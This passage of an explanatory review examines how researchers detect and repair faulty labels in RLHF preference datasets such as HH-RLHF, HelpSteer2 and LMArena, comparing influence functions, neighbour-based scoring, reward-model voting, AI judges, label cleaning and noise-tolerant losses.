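In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence could identify biased labels in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses and, in a separate test, 4.17% to favour more sycophantic ones. A flipped pair had higher influence than an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing. Other methods that ranked pairs scored around 60%. Sycophancy is probably harder to detect than length because it depends on what the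 user said as well as on the response.

These tests favoured the method because the researchers planted a known bias and built a validation set to expose it. A check on the original labels is more convincing. People reviewed the 100 pairs that the length test flagged most strongly and 100 random pairs.

| Pairs reviewed | Wrong label | Correct label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most strongly flagged | 47 | 38 | 15 |
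| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The flagged pairs were more than three times as likely to have a wrong label as the randomly sampled pairs, so the method is useful for deciding what to check first. But deleting all 100 flagged pairs would have discarded 38 with correct labels. In the random sample, 13% of labels were wrong, but with only 100 pairs, the rate across the dataset could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 21%.

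Influence functions depend heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough for accurate results, but they had to resemble the training data. With pairs from HelpSteer2 instead, the score for detecting length bias fell from 80% to 62%. Someone also has to decide in advance which bias to look for. A validation set that favours short answers could flag a rater who rightly chose a long one, and it isn't particularly helpful for finding labels that reward racist jokes.

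Computing requirements are less of a problem. Min and colleagues compressed the gradient for each pair from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Preparing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. But the method relies on approximations, and Min and colleagues warn that the errors may grow with larger models.

### Does a label conflict with similar labels?

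*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that compares each preference pair with others that have similar prompts. It needs neither a trained reward model nor trusted labels.

The name refers to the Shapley value, which divides credit among the members of a team by averaging how much each person adds to every possible group of teammates. Calculating it exactly for training data would require retraining the model on every possible subset. Song and colleagues avoid retraining by putting one pair into a language model's prompt as an example and seeing how it affects predictions about another. This is the "first-order" part of the calculation because it uses one example at a time instead of every combination.

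For each pair, the method finds the 15 others with the most similar prompts. It asks a language model which response the rater chose, first without an example and then with each of the 15 neighbours and its label as an example. The effect of a neighbour is:

shift = log P(recorded label, with the neighbour as an example) − log P(recorded label, with no example)

Suppose the landlord pair wrongly records Response B, the abusive message, as the rater's choice. Without an example, the model gives this label a probability of 30%. When it is first shown a similar pair in which the rater chose a polite letter to a letting agent, the probability falls to 10%. The shift is the natural logarithm of 0.1/0.3, or about −1.1. The method averages the shifts from all 15 neighbours and compares the result with the neighbours' own averages, because some topics produce larger shifts than others.

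An extreme result in either direction is suspicious. A very negative one means that the label seemed plausible until the model was given similar pairs. If the result is very positive, the label usually started out so implausible that almost any example would have made it more likely.

Song and colleagues applied this method to 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF and flagged the 8,500 (5.3%) with the most extreme scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that had most lowered the probability of its label. Safety filters blocked 15 of these comparisons. Gemini judged 3,516 (41%) of the other 8,485 to be contradictions, where at least one of the two labels was clearly wrong.

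The judge rated the flagged label wrong in 2,750 comparisons, or 32.4%. The 41% is higher because it includes comparisons where only the neighbour's label was wrong. Under the same procedure, the judge rated 14.9% of randomly selected labels wrong, so flagging roughly doubled the chance of finding an error. The audit found 3,873 distinct faulty labels, including those of neighbours.

The audit probably missed many more errors. If 14.9% of all labels were wrong by this judge's standard, there would be about 24,000 errors, and the audit would have found about one in six. The rate for randomly chosen labels is close to the 13% that Min and colleagues got from human reviewers, although they checked only helpfulness data.

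The score that worked on HH-RLHF measures how a pair's neighbours affect the model's prediction for that pair. The score derived from the Shapley value instead measures how much a pair helps the model predict its neighbours' labels. In a separate test of the Shapley-derived score, the judge blamed 18 to 19% of the pairs with the highest and lowest values, compared with 20% of random pairs.

The Shapley-derived score did better on HelpSteer2, where raters scored responses from 0 to 4. Song and colleagues used it to find suspicious responses with a perfect score, then paired them with similar responses scored below 2. The AI judge confirmed an inconsistency in 18 of 70 cases, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control group. In one case, a response received a 4 despite listing sources the researchers couldn't verify, while another on the same subject received a 1 for unverifiable studies and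 statistics.

### How far can an AI judge confirm an error?

Song and colleagues also checked HH-RLHF's held-out test set. In one pair, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive. The chosen response suggests trying to drive as a test, and the rejected one recommends taking a bus, a choice that is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

The number of confirmed errors depended on the judge. Gemini confirmed 191 wrong labels from 450 flagged pairs and their neighbours. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same comparisons. At least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. Gemini found a contradiction in 38% of comparisons, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. The much larger audit of the training data used only Gemini, so a stricter judge might have reported far fewer errors there.

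Wrong test labels also make held-out accuracy less trustworthy. Song and colleagues asked three other language models to choose between the responses in pairs whose labels Gemini had judged wrong. In 73 to 83% of these pairs, the models preferred the response that the rater had rejected, compared with 35 to 39% across the whole test set. If Gemini was right, choosing the better response lowered the models' measured accuracy. But language models may share preferences, as the researchers acknowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than new human labels would be.

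The method can't find an error that all the neighbours share. If raters consistently preferred confident answers containing false claims, another label favouring such an answer would match its neighbours, while a careful rater's choice of the accurate answer might look inconsistent. A legitimate minority preference could also look like a contradiction. The judge's instructions were to ignore matters of taste, but it still had to identify which disagreements those were.

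A simpler measure, a pair's loss after 600 steps of DPO, ranked the contradictions slightly better than the neighbour method did. It scored 0.706, compared with 0.657 for the neighbour method, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two require about the same amount of computation, but a developer can compare neighbours before training on the data.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | What it can detect | What it misses |
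|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from more data | Samples of a dataset in several sizes | Accuracy gained per doubling | Redundant pairs | Errors that raters share |
| Tolerance of flipped labels | A dataset with some labels flipped at random | Share of peak accuracy kept | How clearly the labels favour something | Whether they favour the right thing |
| Calibration error | A reward model's predictions and the correct answers | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Overconfidence | Label noise, which can improve the score |
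| Response similarity | Embeddings of both responses | A similarity score for each pair | Nearly identical responses | Wrong labels; small but important differences |
| Held-out accuracy | Pairs kept out of training | Share of choices predicted | Whether choices follow a learnable pattern | Biases that also affect the held-out labels |
| Benchmark accuracy | A trained reward model and fixed questions | Share of questions answered correctly | Weak reward models | Poor fit with the model or prompts used in RLHF |
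| Spurious correctness | A reward model's written reasons and reference explanations | Share of correct choices with unsound reasons | Reliance on superficial traits | Flaws in reward models that give only a score |
| Comparison of trained models | The same model trained on each dataset | Scores on a set of tests | Effects on the abilities tested | Toxicity and bias, unless the tests cover them |
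| Agreement with another reward model | Preference pairs and an independent reward model | Share of labels it agrees with | Unusual or doubtful labels | Errors that the reward model shares |
| Influence functions | A reward model, its training pairs and a trusted validation set | A harm or benefit score for each pair | Labels that conflict with the trusted pairs | Biases that the trusted pairs don't cover |
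| Comparison with neighbours (Song and colleagues) | Preference pairs and a language model | A conflict score for each pair | Labels that conflict with similar ones | Errors common to a whole group of similar pairs |

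## Why has none of these measures been accepted?

Most of these measures are recent, so developers have had little time to adopt them. But three surveys from 2023 had already described the difficulties the measures later ran into, though none claimed that quality is impossible to measure.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) concentrated on the reward model. Developers train one because they can't write down exactly what they want, so they have no correct scores to compare it with. Instead, they test it by using it to train a language model and asking people to judge the results. Casper and colleagues called this method expensive and unreliable, but listed the evaluation of reward models among the problems that better methods could solve.

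In their review of 95 papers, Kirk and colleagues traced the problem to an earlier step, turning a word such as "good" into a question that raters can answer. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, pointed out that researchers were screening out raters who disagreed with known answers or with each other, but nobody had run controlled experiments on how choices made during collection affect the finished model. The survey also noted that Anthropic got good results without detailed quality checks, which may have made a measure seem less urgent.

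### Labels without an answer key

If one rater prefers a sympathetic reply and another prefers a practical one, a developer can't look up who was right. Usually the only way to check a label is to get another judgement, and collecting more judgements doesn't always help. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value one kind of response at 1. Another kind is worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise think it worthless. The first kind therefore wins 60% of comparisons, even though the raters' own valuations of the second average 4. Adding more raters would make this wrong result look more certain.

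The quality of preference data could still be measured without an answer key. Good driving has no answer key either, but researchers can check whether people who pass a driving test have fewer accidents. For preference data, they could check whether people who followed the chosen advice were better off. The main public datasets don't allow this because they record nothing that happened after the rater's choice.

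Developers tend to report reliability because anyone with two sets of labels for the same pairs can calculate kappa in seconds, while testing validity requires deciding what the labels should capture. Kirk and colleagues argue that nearly everyone accepts goals such as "helpful" and "harmless" because the words are vague enough for people to supply their own meanings.

Even an agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing what instructions the raters were given. If detailed guidelines specified the right choice, a kappa of 0.4 suggests that raters misunderstood them or made mistakes, but it may only reflect different tastes if raters were invited to use their own judgement. Kirk and colleagues want researchers to state which approach they took.

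Annotators can also agree closely with each other and still judge poorly. Fernandes and colleagues describe a study of machine translation in which crowdworkers and expert translators ranked the systems completely differently. The crowdworkers were less reliable than some automatic measures, and closer agreement among them would not have fixed this.

### Checks that share the same errors

A reward model can check far more labels than people can, but it may have been trained on labels with the same faults. Djuhera and colleagues used one called FsfairX as an independent check on five datasets, including UltraFeedback. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *RLHF Workflow* how they built reward models like this one from open preference datasets. One of their two training mixtures contained HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences, UltraFeedback and a summarisation dataset, and the other contained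 all the open datasets they had collected. FsfairX was therefore probably trained on UltraFeedback, one of the datasets it was later used to check.

Suppose 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong, and a reward model is also wrong about 20% of the pairs. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the labels and the reward model agree on 68% of pairs:

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

A high agreement rate between the labels and a check on them could mean that the labels are accurate or that the check shares their errors. If both make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, no matter how many labels are wrong.

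Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove this problem. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but also that such judges favour longer answers and their own writing, so it treats its AI judge as a point of comparison rather than the truth. Casper and colleagues cite two experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10% and 46% of the time, so a judge that works well on one task may do badly on another.

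However, some checks are more circular than others. A fact-checker with access to the original sources will make different mistakes from a rater swayed by a confident tone, so agreement between them is more informative than agreement between two reward models trained on similar data.

### Good for chat, bad for safety

LMArena's votes record which responses chatbot users like, so they are useful to a developer who wants to improve a model's tone or layout. But a reward model trained on the same votes usually ranked unsafe responses above safe ones. Movva and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found RLHF with LMArena data made language models less safe. Any single score for this dataset would therefore mislead either a developer who wants to improve tone or layout or one who wants to improve safety.

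Results from Dong and colleagues show that reward models with similar chat scores can differ widely on safety. One model, built on Llama 2 13B and trained on the mixture of four datasets, got 96.4% of RewardBench's ordinary chat questions right but only 55.0% of its safety questions, where guessing would get 50%. Another, built on Llama 3 8B and trained on the broader mixture, scored 99.4% on chat and 87.8% on safety. The base model changed as well as the data, so the broader mixture may not explain the whole improvement. But a developer who looked only at the chat scores would have seen a gain of three points and missed a gain of nearly 33 on safety.

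Quality also depends on which part of the dataset a developer uses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, used only the prompts from HH-RLHF in its RLHF training, leaving out the responses and labels. It first scored the dataset with an open reward model, which gave the chosen responses an average of −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. Only the gap between scores matters, so the negative numbers don't by themselves show that the responses are bad. *Rufus-Air* kept 75,815 of the 112,052 prompts, after training on the unfiltered set had damaged the model's other abilities, especially coding.

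### Damage that averages hide

Comparing only average scores can miss a dataset's effects, because the average can barely change while a model improves at one task and gets much worse at another. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, training Llama 3.1 8B on Code-Preference-Pairs raised its average over 14 tests from 50.09 to 50.16. Its score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 57.9 to 70.7, but its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1.

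Faults in the labels can be even easier to miss. The 1,000 LMArena labels that Movva and colleagues swapped to improve safety make up about 0.4% of the roughly 240,000 votes in the two releases. A reviewer who read 500 random votes would expect to see about two of the swapped labels.

Publishing separate scores for safety, medical advice and other sensitive subjects would help, but someone has to choose the subjects in advance. Feature discovery avoids some of this guesswork, and it found the refusal problem in LMArena. But refusal was one of the more common differences between responses there, and a method with only 32 features per dataset would probably miss a fault that affects one pair in a thousand.

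### Private data

The companies with the largest preference datasets don't let outsiders test measures on them. Shen and colleagues observe that technical reports on leading models stress preference data quality but give little or no detail about the data. This matters because a measure that works on small datasets may not work on large ones. Shen and colleagues compared public datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that adding data improved accuracy on held-out pairs only marginally, but they cite Meta's finding that the reward models for Llama 2 were still improving with 2.9 million examples.

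Secrecy is probably not the main obstacle, though. Researchers have found serious weaknesses in these measures using public data alone, and access to private data wouldn't fix the flaw in calibration error, which can fall when labels get worse. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a promising measure works on the data behind the most widely used models. A company may also have a good measure that it hasn't published.

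### When a measure becomes a target

Fernandes and colleagues quote Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A quality score may therefore become less reliable once developers use it to select training data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, for example, keeps only 10% of each dataset.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and a quirk in the measure gives top scores to 100 worthless ones. Those 100 pairs are 1% of the dataset, but if a developer keeps only the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs, they become 10% of the training data. The measure may be accurate for nearly every pair, but selecting pairs with extreme scores concentrates its mistakes.

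This is better seen as a warning about what would happen to a successful measure than as an explanation of why none has been accepted. No measure so far has been popular enough for developers to spoil it, with the possible exception of the first RewardBench.

### Is a single number worth having?

In some fields, developers can check labels directly. If one program passes its tests and the other fails, a label that favours the failing program is probably wrong. Developers can also compare a maths answer with the correct solution. But these checks cover only part of what matters. A program can pass its tests and still be insecure, and tests can't show which of two correct solutions is explained more clearly.

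Experts can extend this kind of checking to fields such as translation, medicine and law, but they are expensive, and people can still miss errors. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time overlooked more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model.

The best argument against a single number is that a set of tests for particular purposes would be more informative. A developer building a homework helper could check factual accuracy and whether raters rewarded agreement with wrong answers, while one building a companion chatbot would care more about how raters judged responses to users in distress. The evidence favours this approach. Djuhera and colleagues found that developers needed to combine a score for the prompts with a reward model's score for the responses to select good training data.

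A single score is still convenient within one experiment. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* justifies its use of reward model scores partly by the need to sort responses from many sources on a common scale. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the score a general measure of quality. With a set of tests instead, dataset makers could report only the flattering results, so they would need to agree on a core set that everyone reports.

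### What would a useful measure have to do?

Shen and colleagues propose that a measure should work on any dataset of preference pairs and give consistent results across base models. But a developer deciding whether to use a dataset mainly needs to know, before paying for training, how a model trained on it would behave.

These requirements can conflict. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs lowered Llama's score on ARC-Challenge by about ten points but raised Qwen 2.5 7B's by 0.3. No single score for the dataset could predict both results. A measure that predicts behaviour would therefore have to account for the base model, and probably the training method too.

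The closest published result is probably Movva and colleagues' work on LMArena, which traced a reward model's preference for unsafe responses to particular labels. The reward model improved after they swapped those labels, which is good evidence that they had found a cause of the problem. But they tested only the reward model, not a language model trained with it. The earlier study had also reported that LMArena data harmed safety, so they were explaining a known problem rather than predicting a new one.

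Malik and colleagues' benchmark doesn't provide the missing measure of feedback data quality, because a developer can get a score only after training a reward model, and a good score doesn't guarantee good results from RLHF.

In a more convincing test, researchers would take several datasets and publish predictions of how models trained on each would behave, such as how often they would insult people, refuse harmless requests or endorse false claims. They would then train at least two base models on each dataset and compare the results with the predictions, including rare but serious failures as well as averages. The test wouldn't need a huge number of datasets, because a measure with no predictive value has a one in six chance of putting three datasets in the right order, but only a one in 120 chance with five. The expense would come from training the models.

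### What should dataset makers report?

Better documentation would make such tests easier to design and interpret. Kirk and colleagues examined 50 papers on training language models, and only nine described their raters well. Several researchers have proposed what dataset makers and developers should publish.

| Proposal | What to report | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues (2023) | An anonymous ID for the rater behind each label; raters' backgrounds, as far as privacy allows; whether guidelines prescribed the answer or left it to the rater | Whether a few people or one group dominate the labels; how to interpret disagreement |
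| Casper and colleagues (2023) | How the developer selected and trained raters and chose examples; the type of feedback; quality checks and consistency between raters; how training handled disagreement | Whether the collection process could have introduced a bias, and whether anyone looked for it |
| Shen and colleagues (2024) | The gain from using the full dataset instead of 10 to 25% of it; tolerance of flipped labels; calibration error | Whether much of the data is redundant; how clearly the labels favour something |

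Rater IDs are easy to include and have already proved useful. Because Community Alignment includes them, Movva and colleagues could detect a minority of raters who prefer paragraphs to lists, a preference that would otherwise have looked like noise. Companies might object that publishing more about their data would help competitors or people who want to misuse a model. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies could disclose sensitive details privately to auditors, and argue that describing safety measures often doesn't require revealing how to build the system.

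A developer can thoroughly document a careless process, so documentation doesn't make the labels good. A more ambitious approach is to record the reason for each label. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* discusses a method that labels each pair of responses using the written safety rules on which the two responses differ most. If a dataset included the rule behind each label, outsiders could check whether the label followed from the rule, but they would still have to decide whether the rule was good.

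## Can flawed feedback be repaired or replaced?

Developers can prevent bad labels during collection, fix them afterwards, train in a way that tolerates them, or replace human labels altogether. Swapping 1,000 LMArena labels made a reward model much safer, so repair can work when researchers know what the fault is. Usually, though, someone first has to decide which labels are wrong, and the same kind of judge often also scores the result.

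### Separate labels for help and harm

A single choice between two responses combines judgments of how useful and how dangerous each one is. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge these separately. Raters first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

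An ordinary reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A second model, the cost model, learns to score harm:

loss = −log sigmoid(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − Σ log sigmoid(s × C(response))

C is the cost, s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, and the sum covers both responses. The first part ranks the responses by cost. The second pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. Raters would mark both "Pour paint over his car" and "Set fire to his car" as unsafe, so both would get a positive cost, and the cost of arson would be higher. But in HH-RLHF, the paint advice became a chosen response.

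Training then maximises the average reward minus λ times the average cost. The weight λ rises when the cost is above a limit and falls when it is below, so developers choose the limit instead of fixing the trade-off between helpfulness and harm.

PKU-SafeRLHF uses the same approach with 19 categories, and also has raters make a single overall choice on the same pairs. Ji and colleagues trained three small models on each kind of label and compared them with their starting versions. On helpfulness, the models trained on separate labels won 87 to 88% of comparisons, against 81 to 84% for those trained on the single choice. On harmlessness, they won 87 to 94%, against 86 to 89%. But the single-choice models were trained with ordinary RLHF and the others with the constrained version, so the training method may explain some of the difference.

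Raters still decide what counts as harmful, and their mistakes can affect evaluation as well as training. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF and scored them partly with reward and cost models trained on the same dataset. If the dataset's raters had treated every mention of drugs as harmful, those scores would reward models for making the same error. The paper also used GPT-4o and Perspective API for evaluation, which may make different errors.

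### Better-prepared raters

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets collect more information about each response. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) describes how HelpSteer2 gives every response separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Raters later compared pairs of responses directly, choosing from seven options to show how strongly they preferred one. The separate verbosity score lets a developer check whether raters found long answers more helpful, which an ordinary label would not show.

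Preparing feedback more carefully doesn't guarantee better results. Training on the original HelpSteer barely raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score in Djuhera and colleagues' tests of general abilities, and OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with each other no more often than its unscreened ones.

Commercial buyers can correct problems while the data is still arriving. Lambert describes a typical contract as weekly batches delivered over about six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches, which help them and the supplier settle what data is needed. They hope the data will be improving their model by the fourth or fifth week. Buyers therefore judge the labels partly by their own tests of the model, and a fault those tests don't cover can go uncorrected in every batch.

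Lambert also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should rate the responses, a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman. Having someone else rate them might reduce the reward for flattery, but it makes long conversations impractical because each turn depends on a choice made in real time.

### What people found when they re-read disputed pairs

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) scored the responses in HH-RLHF with eight public reward models. They then sorted the pairs by how many models scored the rater's chosen response higher.

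| Reward models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Three people then re-read 40 pairs from each group, 160 in all. For each pair, they judged whether the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad, and explained their answer. As in Anthropic's original project, they had no strict definition of "better".

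When no reward model scored a pair's chosen response higher, the re-readers usually disagreed with the label too. In one of these pairs, a user planning a date liked the idea of board games and asked for other suggestions. The chosen response offered to design a customised game, while the rejected one suggested dancing, a long walk or cooking together.

Among the pairs in this group where the majority opposed the label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to clear mistakes by the original rater. The rest involved differences of taste or two bad responses. The published percentages fit 33 such pairs. Clear mistakes would then account for 21, or about half, of the 40 pairs that the group contributed. Unanimous opposition from reward models is therefore a good reason to check a label, but not enough to show that it is wrong. The paper later treats the 64% as the share of all human mistakes that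 fall in this group, which is a different quantity.

Pairs on which the reward models disagreed had other problems. In the harmlessness data, re-readers often marked both responses as bad, an option the original raters didn't have. In some pairs, for example, both responses gave workable advice on cheating in an exam. The re-readers' written explanations made it possible to identify why they disagreed with each other. The main causes were different thresholds for what was good enough (37%), different criteria (29%) and subjective questions such as where to travel (28%). Only 2% of cases were due to an original labelling mistake.

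Yeh and colleagues chose public reward models partly because they expected them to be less affected by errors in HH-RLHF than models trained on it. But their appendix lists HH-RLHF in the training data of five of the eight. This overlap makes it more striking when all eight models' scores contradict a label, since five of them were trained on similar labels. It also makes mistakes that HH-RLHF's raters made consistently more likely to go unnoticed.

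The researchers used these findings to clean the dataset automatically. They flipped the labels that no reward model supported and removed the harmlessness pairs with one to three votes, which make up about 8% of the dataset. They then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o rated this model's responses at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data.

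A separate reward model gave the cleaned version an average score of 7.32, compared with 5.30 for the original. Flipping labels alone raised the score only to 6.00, so most of the gain came from removing pairs. However, flipping every label with three votes or fewer scored 7.40, so the re-reading did not clearly produce a better rule than this crude one.

### Is it better to remove suspect pairs or flip them?

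Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, whose training sets range from 8,677 to 160,800 pairs. The methods find suspect data in several ways:

- **One AI judge.** GPT-4o scores both responses, and a label is suspect if the rejected response scores higher.
- **Reward gap.** Eight models train on the dataset itself, and the pairs with the smallest average gap in favour of the chosen response are suspect.
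- **Voting.** Six public reward models score each pair, and a label is suspect if all six, or more than half, prefer the rejected response.
- **Prompt tags.** A language model tags each prompt by topic and purpose, and the method keeps 6,000 prompts with the most tags or the greatest variety. It never looks at the labels.
- **Difficulty.** This method measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response. One version scores only the chosen response, and two others compare it with the rejected one.

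For each method, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned data. GPT-4o compared its responses to 200 prompts with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data, and a reward model not used in the cleaning scored the responses. The table shows the average scores for the five methods tried with both removal and flipping. In each cell, the first number is for removing suspect pairs and the second is for flipping their labels.

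| How the method finds suspect labels | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All six reward models | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| More than half of the six | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
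| Difference in difficulty | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removing pairs scored higher than flipping them in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removal also scored higher than no cleaning 13 times, while flipping did so only three times, once by 0.005 points.

Flipping a label helps only if the rejected response is better. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither response to such a prompt is likely to be worth imitating. Some flagged labels were also correct, so flipping them created new errors. The LMArena swaps probably worked better because the researchers had already identified a specific fault in those labels.

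Removing pairs whose labels more than half of the reward models contradicted gave the highest average score on all four datasets. The researchers repeated this test with four other base models. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the method raised the average score for all five models, but on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 it did so in only five of the ten cases. Yeh had also helped develop this voting method earlier, so the benchmark's makers had some interest in its success.

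They suggest that several judges work better than one because a single judge has to choose one response even when both are harmful, and so keeps about half of these pairs. Several judges would give mixed votes, they argue, making removal more likely. But if each of six votes were a coin toss, four or more would oppose the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge. Its advantage must come from something else, such as reward models that were better judges than GPT-4o.

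### How much of the gain comes from better labels?

GPT-4o's comparisons may make the cleaning methods look better than they are, because the published figure counts ties as successes. Two identical models that tied on 30% of prompts would each "win or tie" 65% of the time. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods won or tied at least 58% of comparisons, but only three raised the average reward score.

GPT-4o also followed the same instructions when cleaning the data and when scoring answers. These told it to consider depth and level of detail, which could favour longer answers in both roles. Despite this overlap, the version that removed the pairs GPT-4o had flagged won or tied only 49% of comparisons on HH-RLHF. The separate reward model is a better check, although such models often learn from similar preference data. Yeh and Li used two further reward models to confirm their results, but one came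 from the same developer as a member of the voting committee.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with labels. Keeping only the 6,000 HH-RLHF prompts with the most tags raised the average score from 6.00 to 6.72, even though this discarded over 96% of the data and involved no label checking. Each model was trained for one pass over its data, so a smaller dataset also meant a much shorter training run. Comparing each method with a random sample of the same size would help separate these effects, but none of the 13 methods was tested this way.

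The results for PKU-SafeRLHF are also puzzling. Removing only the pairs whose labels conflicted with all six reward models lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but also removing those whose labels conflicted with four or five raised it to 8.48. Label quality alone seems unlikely to explain both results.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels, they can't measure how many errors a method catches or how many good labels it discards. They also warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority views, as removing inconsistent raters might.

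### A loss that expects wrong labels

Developers can instead leave the labels alone and change how the model learns from them. One method, rDPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, assumes that a share ε of the labels are wrong and corrects the DPO loss accordingly:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and the model gives an 80% probability to the response that is really better. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the label is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. The corrected loss is −0.24 if the label is right and 2.07 if it is wrong. Over four right labels and one wrong one, the corrected loss averages 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss if every label were right.

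This correction works only if the errors are random, equally likely on every pair, and less common than correct labels. The developer also needs a good estimate of the error rate, ε. If the labels favor one kind of response for a reason other than random error, the correction exaggerates that preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer a response that opens with a compliment. A developer who assumes that 20% of labels are wrong would train the model as if 67% preferred it. Assuming 40% would make the preference look unanimous and treat everyone else's honest choices as mistakes.

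Errors concentrated in one subject cause a similar problem. In the earlier example where every wrong label concerned medical advice, the better response won only 20% of those comparisons. Correcting for the dataset's overall error rate of 5% would lower that to about 17%, so the model would learn a stronger preference for the worse response. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that inconsistent feedback is especially common in subjective tasks, where disagreement is also least likely to be random error.

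In Yeh and Li's experiments, rDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. On HH-RLHF, for example, rDPO averaged 4.24 and DPO 6.00. They list the same training settings for both methods, so rDPO might do better with settings chosen for it. Removing suspect pairs by majority vote improved rDPO's score on every dataset, which suggests that its corrected loss did not remove the need for cleaning.

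### Does AI feedback avoid the problem?

In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles, and a model judges which of two responses follows them better. Anthropic used this method for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) found that training on labels from a weak language model could give better results than training on human labels. But reward models scored the results, and one of them, RM-Mistral-7B, had itself been trained partly on the AI labels in UltraFeedback, according to Yeh and colleagues.

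An older toxicity comparison has a similar weakness. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, collected 425,000 text openings in 17 languages, had models continue a sample of them, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. They compared two versions of Google's Gemma 7B, one trained on human preferences and the other on AI preferences. The version trained on AI preferences was less toxic in English, while the one trained on human preferences was less toxic in the other languages.

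Both versions were trained only on English preference data, so the results in other languages may reflect how well each kept its abilities outside English. The AI-feedback version also used DPO, which earlier work had linked to weaker multilingual performance. The English result is more relevant, but Jain and colleagues suspect that language models and Perspective rate toxicity in similar ways, while people judge it with more nuance. They also warn that datasets curated by models can underrepresent veiled toxicity. If so, an AI judge and Perspective could both miss the same polite insults.

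AI feedback has some of the same inconsistencies as human feedback. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores for individual responses with direct choices between them. About 60% of the feedback could give contradictory preferences depending on the method, and the problem appeared in both human and AI feedback. Ties may account for some of this. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the responses equal in 47% of direct comparisons, but its separate scores were equal in 57%. Researchers who replace people with a model therefore still have to decide whether to ask for scores or direct choices.

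### Combining people and models

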